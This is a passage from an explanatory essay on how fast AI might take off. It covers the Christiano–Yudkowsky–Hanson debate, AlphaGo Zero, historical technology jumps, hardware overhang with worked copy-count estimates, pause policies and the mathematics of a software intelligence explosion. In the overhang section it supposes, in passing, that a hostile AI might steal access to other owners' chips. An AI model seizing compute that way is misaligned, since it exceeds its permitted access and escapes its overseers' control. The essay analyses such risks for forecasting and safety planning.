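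Only the second clearly supports Christiano. Ngo called the percentages very rough, but he had a specific reason to take the first seriously. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through 1/(1 − *p*) people on average before someone gets it wrong. That average is 10 people at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The same formula describes the reactor below its threshold, and it shows how a small gain in learning could produce a much larger gain in what a group knows.

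Ngo also gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticising them in 1969. Training might also go wrong as evolution did, because developers who cannot specify the abilities they most want may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the results generalise.

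A commenter answered that Christiano's point is about what developers search for, not how well they search. Even clumsy developers would build steadily more useful systems if they kept choosing the more useful one. Ngo himself offered another reason to expect steady progress. An animal needs every essential ability to survive, but people can supply whatever an AI lacks, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still earn money.

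Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, doubts that the human jump has an equivalent in AI. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let people keep that knowledge, which made a huge untapped resource available to them. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that AI research has no untapped resource as large as that one, which he puts at a factor of about a billion. Each leading model already uses far more compute than the last, so reusing all the compute spent on earlier models would add relatively little.

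Human evolution therefore shows that a modest change to a mind can have vast effects, but it is weak evidence that AI will develop the same way. Language models already learn from the written culture that chimpanzees never had. Ngo, who was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's case than Pope was, said writing his critique had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned the board game Go without studying human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, but the new program did both with a single network. It played against itself, searched possible continuations to find better moves than the network first suggested, and adjusted the network to favour those moves. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version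 of AlphaGo yet.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson. Players had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind built a stronger program by discarding all of it. The program was also simpler than its predecessors and did not depend on parts from many specialised companies, although Hanson's account had led Yudkowsky to expect that it would. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happened without any AI redesigning itself, and that the speed surprised even him.

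Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another powerful, simple tool. Computers already had superhuman tools for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and these had not brought anyone close to general intelligence. He argued that useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and that finding one more shows little about how many are still missing. In his interview with AI Impacts, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump in progress, but said it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

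Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated how sharply progress in Go had broken from its trend. Before DeepMind, Go programs were often the work of a single programmer. A large laboratory then applied far more money and skill to a problem that had attracted little of either, so he expected rapid progress. He guessed that the curve would look reasonable if Elo, a rating based on game results, were plotted against spending. Critics find this answer too easy, because after almost any surprise someone can find a measure by which progress was smooth.

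The result counts against Hanson's belief that a large stock of human knowledge protects against rapid gains, at least where an AI can generate its own experience. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulation, so a program can play millions of games quickly. The result counts less against Christiano. He predicts smooth progress where many people are already spending heavily, and almost nobody had a commercial reason to build a superhuman Go player.

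### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in the history of other technologies. For each technology, researchers chose a metric, such as speed or explosive power, and expressed the size of a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level.

Suppose a machine's score has been rising by 2 points a year and now stands at 100. If next year's machine scores 300 instead of 102, the extra 198 points equal 99 years of progress at the old rate. But if the score had been growing by 2 per cent a year, the same jump would equal only about 54 years. Because the size of a jump in years can depend heavily on the curve fitted to past scores, AI Impacts called a discontinuity "robust" only if it did not depend much on such choices.

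AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began by offering between $50 and $500 for good examples of discontinuous progress, as the magazine Discover reported. At that point the project had found two jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, the nuclear bomb (about 6,000 years) and a set of improvements in high-temperature superconductors from 1986. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, studied 37 technological trends and reported ten jumps of more than a century, along with five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The project's main page lists 53 events that were smaller or less robust than the top ten.

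Some of the jumps were very large. According to AI Impacts, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, and the second, in 1866, put it 1,335 years ahead. These figures are so large partly because ships had been getting faster so slowly. They also measure a message's speed, not its usefulness. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, so it changed very little at the time.

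The ten large jumps do not give the probability of a jump in AI, because the 37 trends were not a random sample. People sent in technologies they thought had advanced suddenly, sometimes for a reward, and the researchers kept the most promising for closer study. Jumps should therefore be more common in the sample than in technology generally. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate and quicker survey, found 12 possible big discontinuities among 50 technologies and guessed that about a third of them, or 4 in 50, would survive closer study. A respondent who knew how AI Impacts had chosen its cases thought even 4 in 50 might be too high.

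The study supports Christiano's claim that large jumps are unusual, but it also shows that they happen. Ngo questions how well older technologies compare with AI, because the compute that AI depends on has been getting exponentially cheaper and because training determines the details of a neural network more than human design does. He would look instead at fields that rely on another resource whose price is falling rapidly, such as DNA sequencing. If a new idea becomes more powerful with more compute, finding it late would produce a larger jump than finding it early, which is the basis of the hardware overhang argument.

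### The record of AI progress to September 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A new model far better than the last would raise the top score well above its trend. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

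That was an increase in speed, without a sudden jump in the score. The best score was 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for its o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Growth of 15 points a year from there would give about 166 by September 2026, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 167 for OpenAI's new model. Another Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on this index has therefore been faster but steady since 2024, although METR found in 2026 that progress on Anthropic's own index had sped up.

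This fits Christiano's expectations for the period before very powerful AI, but the index cannot settle the dispute because its points have no fixed relation to what an AI can do in the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, which is steady growth on a logarithmic scale. The year it rises from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper about an improved test score, while the year it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society.

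A combined score can also hide a jump in one dangerous ability if other abilities improve as usual. It covers only systems that have been tested, so it can't show what a method nobody has invented yet would do. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that his more confident claims were about AI well beyond the early stages. This left them few nearer-term forecasts to disagree about, although they eventually found one to bet on, about a mathematics competition.

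### Byrnes's argument for a new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, argues that a sudden jump is still likely. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) accepts that language models have improved gradually, but he does not expect them to become superintelligent. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that AI researchers have not yet discovered. Once they discover it, he expects it to need much less compute than today's leading models use.

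Byrnes argues that language models became useful so early because they learn largely by imitating what people have written, so they can give a helpful answer without being able to work it out for themselves. An AI using the new method would have to figure things out on its own. While it did this badly, it would be worse than existing products at almost everything, and few people would pay for it or notice it. By the time it did anything impressive, it would already have most of what it needed for superintelligence. He guesses that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years, which a small team could finish quickly.

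If he is right, Christiano's premises could hold for the AI industry as a whole but fail for the system that matters most. Slightly worse versions of the new method would exist, but language models would already do the same work better, so those versions would earn little and attract little investment. Epoch's index could rise steadily until the new system appeared, because none of the leading scores would come from that system's predecessors.

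Byrnes's argument relies on several uncertain claims. Hanson thinks the brain's abilities come from many well-tuned parts, and he reads the research on human origins as evidence of several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change in its basic design. Language models may also become superintelligent before anyone finds Byrnes's method, or help researchers find it. The new system would then arrive in a world that other AI had already changed, as Christiano expects, though it could still be far more capable than anything before it. New AI methods have often needed years of adjustment and larger computers before they worked well, and Byrnes has to explain why this one would need so little of either. He answers that the early versions would go unnoticed until most of the work was done. This is plausible, but no AI method has yet gone from obscurity to superhuman ability across many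 fields in that way.

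## Hardware overhang

Byrnes expects the learning method he describes to need far less compute than today's leading models. If he is right, enough chips may already be installed to run thousands of copies when someone discovers it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. In the opposite case, someone develops the software while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare until the price falls.

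An overhang could shorten a takeoff even if AI never improved its own design. One human-level AI adds only one worker, but a million copies would outnumber the research staff of all the AI companies combined.

### Origins of the idea

*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented at a conference in October 2010, summarises a popular forecast that human-level AI would exist before 2060. According to this forecast, cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and programmers would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades.

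Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, took this objection seriously, noting that computers had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970 and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not improved in proportion. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

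Sandberg then asked how much hardware would be available when human-level AI arrived. If hardware had been the obstacle, the first such AI would need the largest computer its developers could afford, leaving little for copies. An intelligence explosion would then at first go no faster than the growth of hardware. If software had been the obstacle, computers would have continued to improve well beyond what a human-level AI needed, and its developers could run many copies at once. He concluded that software optimists should expect an early, gradual takeoff and software pessimists a late, sudden one, and that a late but smooth takeoff seemed hard to defend.

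That last claim is too strong. A late takeoff could be smooth if chips stopped improving, or if the software arrived in many useful steps, each of which made use of more of the hardware. Hanson's view of AI progress is close to the second possibility.

Salamon (2011) argued that the hardware already available might run AI at far more than human speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser discussed a "computing overhang" in their 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Bostrom later gave hardware as one reason a takeoff would probably be fast. He treated the speed of AI progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought hardware might have low recalcitrance because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it.

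Bostrom's chapter *Forms of Superintelligence* explains that digital minds could use spare hardware quickly because they would be easy to copy and could share memories. If a billion copies of an AI stored what they learned in a common format, they could pool it every hour.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three steps:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful while nobody knows how to write the software for human-level AI.
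2. Someone works out the software, and it runs on a small fraction of the existing chips.
3. Its owner puts many more chips to work, running a large number of copies or a smaller number at higher speed.

If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it halves eight times in 20 years, making compute 256 times cheaper. An AI that would have needed $1 billion of hardware at the start would need about $4 million at the end. A developer with $1 billion could then run 256 copies on the first day instead of one.

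The first step assumes that extra hardware cannot make up for weak software. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found this surprising because, if hardware is cheap, useful and can partly replace good software, developers should already have used a great deal of it on the way to human level. Another participant suggested that the right method might not work at all until it was complete, so extra hardware could not have helped earlier. But he admitted that one would then have to explain why the method would start working so suddenly. The first step therefore depends on whether AI arrives by a jump.

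The development of language models has been mostly consistent with the objection, since developers did not leave hardware idle while they waited for better ideas. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports that they increased the compute used to train AI models about a hundred-million-fold between 2010 and early 2024 (Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*).

The second step requires the new software to suit existing chips. Manufacturers design AI chips for the arithmetic that current networks need, often at low numerical precision. An AI that worked very differently might run badly on them. It might also run inefficiently at first on any chip, though engineers can often make new software run much faster within months.

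For the third step, the owner has to obtain the chips and the electricity to run them, and the work has to be divisible among many copies. A thousand copies can check a thousand designs at once, but they can't complete one long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster. Running each copy faster would help with that. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about two billion cycles in the same time. This comparison overstates the likely gain for present AI, which needs a huge number of operations to produce each word.

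Even if all three steps hold, the gain happens only once. After every available chip is running the new AI, further growth has to come from new chips or better software. An overhang could therefore make a takeoff start very fast and then slow down.

### Four kinds of overhang

Writers use "overhang" for at least four kinds of reserve, and some would take much longer to use than others.

Hardware overhang, as AI Impacts defines it, consists of existing chips that are used for other work. A company can switch its own chips to a new AI within hours, but it would have to rent or buy chips that belong to others. A hostile AI might steal access to those.

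A second reserve is hardware that a developer could afford but has not bought. If an AI runs on $100 million of hardware and a government is willing to spend $100 billion, the government can pay for a thousand copies. But manufacturers would first have to make the chips and build the data centres, and a sudden rush of orders would raise prices. The simple mathematical model of overhangs in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that using this reserve takes about a year.

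The third comes from the difference between the compute needed to train an AI and the compute needed to run one copy. As soon as training ends, the developer can run many copies of the AI on the same computer, so this overhang exists even if no chip was ever idle. The essay calls this the training/inference asymmetry (inference means running a trained model) and measures it by the number of AI researchers the developer could run.

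The fourth is better methods that nobody has found or applied yet. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI has automated AI research, software could still become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. That estimate depends on guesses about limits that nobody has come near. Finding such gains would also take research, whereas a company can switch chips at once.

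Developers can also get more from an existing model by giving it tools, letting it work for longer or having several copies check one another. These methods use a lot of compute per task, and the essay on pauses argues that this could make a takeoff safer. In its example, a developer runs ten AI researchers in 2029, each using a thousand times the usual compute, instead of waiting until 2030 and starting with 10,000 that each use far less. People would then see AI researchers at work while there were still only a few.

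### How many copies one training run leaves room for

The training-to-running gap is easy to estimate. The following figures are an illustration and do not describe a particular model. Suppose a developer trains an AI with 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days:

- A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the computer performs about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second.
- The trained AI needs 2 × 10^12 operations to produce one token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.
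- Each copy produces 10 tokens per second, so it needs 2 × 10^13 operations per second.
- Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 2.9 million copies.

Ten tokens per second is about three times as fast as people talk. The copies could also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an office worker.

The number is so large because training covers a vast amount of text in a short time. The training run above would process about 83 trillion tokens, or 9.6 million every second. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about three times as many operations in training as it does when the finished AI runs. The same computer could therefore run the finished AI at about 29 million tokens per second, enough for 2.9 million copies at 10 tokens per second each.

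The size of the model does not affect the number of copies in this calculation. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing power to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also requires a computer ten times as powerful. Training on more text does raise the number of copies. The essay on pauses assumes that when developers use 100 times as much training compute, they make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. They could then run ten times as many copies.

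The calculation omits several things that would reduce the number of copies or their output. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model, because they spend more time fetching data from memory. If they ran at a fifth of the training rate, there would be about 580,000 copies. Each copy also needs memory for the document or conversation it is working on, which limits how many can share a chip. Some AIs write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If an AI needed 100 tokens of reasoning for every token of finished text, 2.9 million copies would produce only as much finished text as about 29,000 copies that needed no reasoning.

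The 2.9 million copies would also be worth less than 2.9 million different experts, because they would share the same knowledge and blind spots. The essay on pauses assumes that a hundred times as many copies do only ten times as much research, so output grows with the square root of their number. By that rule, 2.9 million copies would do about 1,700 times as much research as one. They would do even less if they had to wait for scarce compute to test their ideas.

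The estimate also leaves out chips the developer owns but did not use for the training run, and chips it could rent. The true number could be higher or lower, but even a hundredth of the estimate would be 29,000 copies.

### Whether AI spending has used up the overhang

AI companies now spend so much on chips that Sandberg's picture of unused hardware looks out of date. Lovely wrote in February 2024 that the supply of AI chips had not kept up with demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of that pays for data centres that run AI from the day they open.

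A chip that already runs AI can still form part of an overhang, because its owner can replace the old model with a new one. But if the old model was doing useful work, the switch adds only the new model's improvement over it. Even on every chip in the world, a slightly better AI would change little, while a much more capable one would change a great deal. Heavy use of weaker AI therefore reduces the overhang only if progress is gradual. If Byrnes is right about a new method, the industry is building the chips that method will run on.

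Spending has also reduced the second kind of overhang, the hardware that developers could afford but haven't bought, though a good deal remains. The four companies' planned spending equals about 0.7 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy, and governments have spent much larger shares of output on wars. The third kind has grown, because the hardware used for a larger training run can run more copies of the trained model.

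*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* is an attempt to combine these effects. Like Davidson's model, it multiplies spending, operations per dollar and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the product reaches a fixed level. Developers who spend ten times as much therefore reach that level with software a tenth as efficient, so a tenfold software improvement remains to be made after takeoff begins. Automated researchers could find software improvements much faster than anyone could build new data centres, and there would be more of these researchers because the training run was larger.

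The essay compares a baseline with a case in which developers use up the spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of progress per year. If the number of AI researchers does not depend on the size of the training run, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. According to the essay, these speeds are illustrative and some of the inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of the result matters. Raising investment in Davidson's 2023 model moved its results in the same direction.

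A commenter objected that the essay treats the spending reserve as fixed. The commenter argued that the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run is what matters, and that the total number of chips was doubling every couple of years as spending on chip production grew. Developers who wait would have more chips to move into a single run later, so spending more now could reduce the overhang. This is a good argument for using existing chips sooner, but it does not show that building more chips makes a takeoff slower.

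Spending on chips has probably made the original kind of overhang much smaller for AI that improves gradually. It has not removed overhangs in general, and it has made an unexpected leap in software more dangerous, because more chips would already be available to run the new software.

### The argument against pausing

Delaying AI looks risky if hardware accumulates while the software is still missing. Sandberg noticed this in 2010 and suggested that people who feared a late, sudden takeoff might try to remove the obstacles to AI software early, or even slow the improvement of chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to slow chips. The same reasoning later became an argument against pausing AI development. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang. Chips would continue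 to improve, and the first run after the moratorium could be far larger than the last one before it.

OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff to be slow. He argued that an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". But the document also said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

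One reader on LessWrong thought Altman had the effect backwards, because if AGI arrived very soon, developers could still spend much more on training. Another reader answered that Altman probably meant the falling price of compute, which might let AGI run on a small group of computers, or even a laptop, after a ten-year delay. Both effects are real, since developers could still buy more hardware if AGI came early, and more hardware would already exist if it came late.

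The first reader also distinguished two ways for AGI to take ten years. Researchers might need ten years of continuous work, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Both are ten-year timelines, but only the second involves a pause, so "short timelines are safer" is a confusing way to argue against pausing.

A year after Altman's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely pointed out that even one per cent of that sum would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. He predicted that Altman would not raise the money, but thought the plan was hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that an overhang is a reason to hurry, since more chips would make the overhang worse.

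Defenders of the plan answered that new AI chips would go straight into use, so developers would learn from each increase in scale instead of putting a large reserve of chips to use all at once. That may be true of chips that run gradually improving AI. But factories can make other kinds of chip, and the finished chips would still be available if someone found a much better algorithm. Lovely's charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not refute the overhang argument, which could be correct even if the person who made it later acted against it.

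Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject this argument for racing ahead. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that hurrying would not prevent a sudden change. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter AIs to run at thousands of times the speed of human thought. They see a lot of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about 100 watts. They add that if training is what takes so much hardware, the same hardware could run copies of the AI once training ends.

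They also deny that building successive AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make them safe. Nobody knows how to train an AI that reliably cares about what its developers want, and they think the research needed to find out must be done in sequence, which takes time. They call Altman's argument an excuse and see his later pursuit of chips as evidence of this.

Their reply shows that racing cannot remove the training-to-running gap or the unused gains in algorithms, but a badly designed pause could still enlarge both. The dispute also depends on when extra time is most valuable. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time is worth more during a takeoff than before it, because people can then study systems close to the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want the time before takeoff, since they expect a mistake with the first sufficiently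 powerful AI to be fatal.

### What different pauses would leave in reserve

The effect of a pause depends on which inputs to AI continue to grow. If everyone on Earth fell asleep for 20 years and then carried on as before, AI would arrive 20 years later, but the takeoff would be no faster because no chips or ideas would have accumulated. The table compares this complete pause with three partial ones.

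| What stops | What continues | Reserve at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip production and research on algorithms | More chips and better methods, not yet combined in a large run |
| Chip production | Research, and training on existing chips | Fewer chips than without the pause, and fewer software gains left to find |
| Research on algorithms | Chip production and larger training runs | More software gains left to find, and room for more copies after each run |
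| All three | Nothing | About the same as at the start |

A pause that covers only training runs creates the overhang that critics usually have in mind. If the stock of AI chips doubles every two years, it grows by about 19 per cent during a six-month pause and becomes 32 times as large during a ten-year one. Algorithms would improve too, although researchers would find it harder to tell which ones worked at large scale. A long-standing cap on training would also help anyone who broke it, because a single secret run could produce an AI far ahead of all others.

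Governments could limit the jump by lifting the cap gradually. After a ten-year pause, they might let the largest training run double every six months, so a 32-fold increase would take two and a half years. This would work only if they could still enforce the cap when the reward for breaking it was greatest.

In the essay on pauses, a pause on algorithms does worst because untapped software gains are the ones AI researchers could use fastest. The essay even suggests that work on more efficient software could make the world safer, despite bringing powerful AI sooner. That conclusion needs much better evidence than the essay's model provides. The essay itself says that it took 33 hours to produce and may be wrong in important ways.

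Limits on chips do the most to limit the overhang, because they restrict the hardware available to every kind of AI, including AI based on methods not yet discovered. They would still leave some reserve if manufacturers kept their factories ready to restart. They also conflict most directly with what AI companies are doing, as Sandberg foresaw when he asked who would want to slow the improvement of chips.

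The slowdowns proposed in 2026 only partly address hardware overhang. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Evaluators could find out how many copies of a model a company can run after training, but they would not change the number of chips. Coordination on pace could enlarge an overhang if companies delayed their largest training runs but kept building data centres at the planned rate. It could reduce one if they also limited their chip purchases.

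Short pauses matter much less. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years, it grows by about 1.3 per cent in two weeks, which is too little to make a takeoff noticeably more abrupt.

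## When AI that improves AI would accelerate

Spare hardware speeds up AI progress only once, so lasting acceleration needs another source. If AI improves its own software, the same chips can do more research, which improves the software again. If progress keeps speeding up this way without more chips, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. This happens only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the research gets harder.

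### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further unit of improvement takes).

Predicting growth from Bostrom's relation requires specifying how recalcitrance changes. Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, so optimisation power rises in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, ability grows by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth shrinks. If recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and this is the only one of the three cases that is an explosion.

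Computer chips are a well-documented case of research getting harder. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip makers kept up that pace by hiring more people. An AI that improved its own software would in effect add researchers with every improvement, because the same chips could run more copies of it. Forecasters have to estimate whether it would add them quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

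### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a rule for rising difficulty in 1995, and most recent models of AI research start from it. In the form that Ord gives, it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of AI software, which here means how much research work AI can do per unit of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
- δ is a constant for the basic productivity of researchers.
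- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.4, then each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 24 per cent.

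With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down because β is positive. Once AI does all the research, however, *L* depends on *A*. If *C* is the stock of chips used for research, the amount of AI labour is *C* · *A*. Substituting this for *L* gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Since δ and *C* are constant, the growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so growth accelerates when *r* exceeds 1.

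The same ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a small example to show why 1 is the threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. If it takes four, the pace stays at two months per doubling.

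The symbol *r* means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The equation treats every improvement in software as an increase in the number of equally able researchers, which leaves out part of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

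### Two worked cases

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, that is about 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The table shows both cases and the borderline between them, assuming the first doubling takes three months.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
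| Second doubling | 2.6 months | 3 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 3 months | 10.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 17 months | 30 months | 61 months |
| All further doublings | over by month 23 | never end | never end |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink and add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the first. Taken literally, the equation makes software infinitely good after 23 months, which nobody in the field expects. Ord compares it to a model of exponential population growth, which can be accurate for a long time before crowding makes it wrong.

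Even in the slowing case, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in five years, after ten doublings. Eth and Davidson calculate a faster example, in which *r* is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. An *r* below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but progress could still be dangerously fast for a year or two.

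### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any research, as long as the relation between effort and progress stays the same afterwards. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that *r* equals software's growth rate divided by effort's. For example, for algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year, and estimate from American employment and degree figures that the number of programmers grew by about 7 per cent a year. This gives an *r* of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

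The same method shows that *r* can be high even when ideas get much harder to find. Chip density doubled every two years for forty years, or 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings. So *r* for chip density was nearly 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced nearly five doublings of density.

The best-known estimates for AI software come from Epoch AI, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for language models and image recognition in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The table combines figures from Eth and Davidson with a comparison in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

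| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
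| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include 1. The input data are also crude. For image recognition, Epoch counted researchers in the field, although their average skill may have changed as the field grew. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how efficiently a trained system runs.

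Eth and Davidson first guess that *r* is between 1 and 4. They raise the historical figures because those leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments during the years behind these estimates but would not in a software intelligence explosion. Within this range, progress could either accelerate or slow down. Scarce compute could also matter apart from its effect on *r*. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, an explosion separately requires that AI labour can readily substitute for compute.

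In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI that improves AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But in the research equation, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero, which every estimate in the table already allows for. Anyone arguing against an explosion has to show that β is larger than λ.

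### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought went on to simulate how much progress AI would make after it had taken over AI research. They arrived at a median *r* of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch's figure for image recognition:

1. They started from Epoch's 1.4.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets developers train more capable AI.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements after the main training, such as better prompts and tools.
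4. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger computers on which to find easy new gains.
6. They cut it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

Each adjustment is partly guesswork, and several are large enough to change the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling in the second step on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without that step, the calculation gives 0.6, and progress slows down. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

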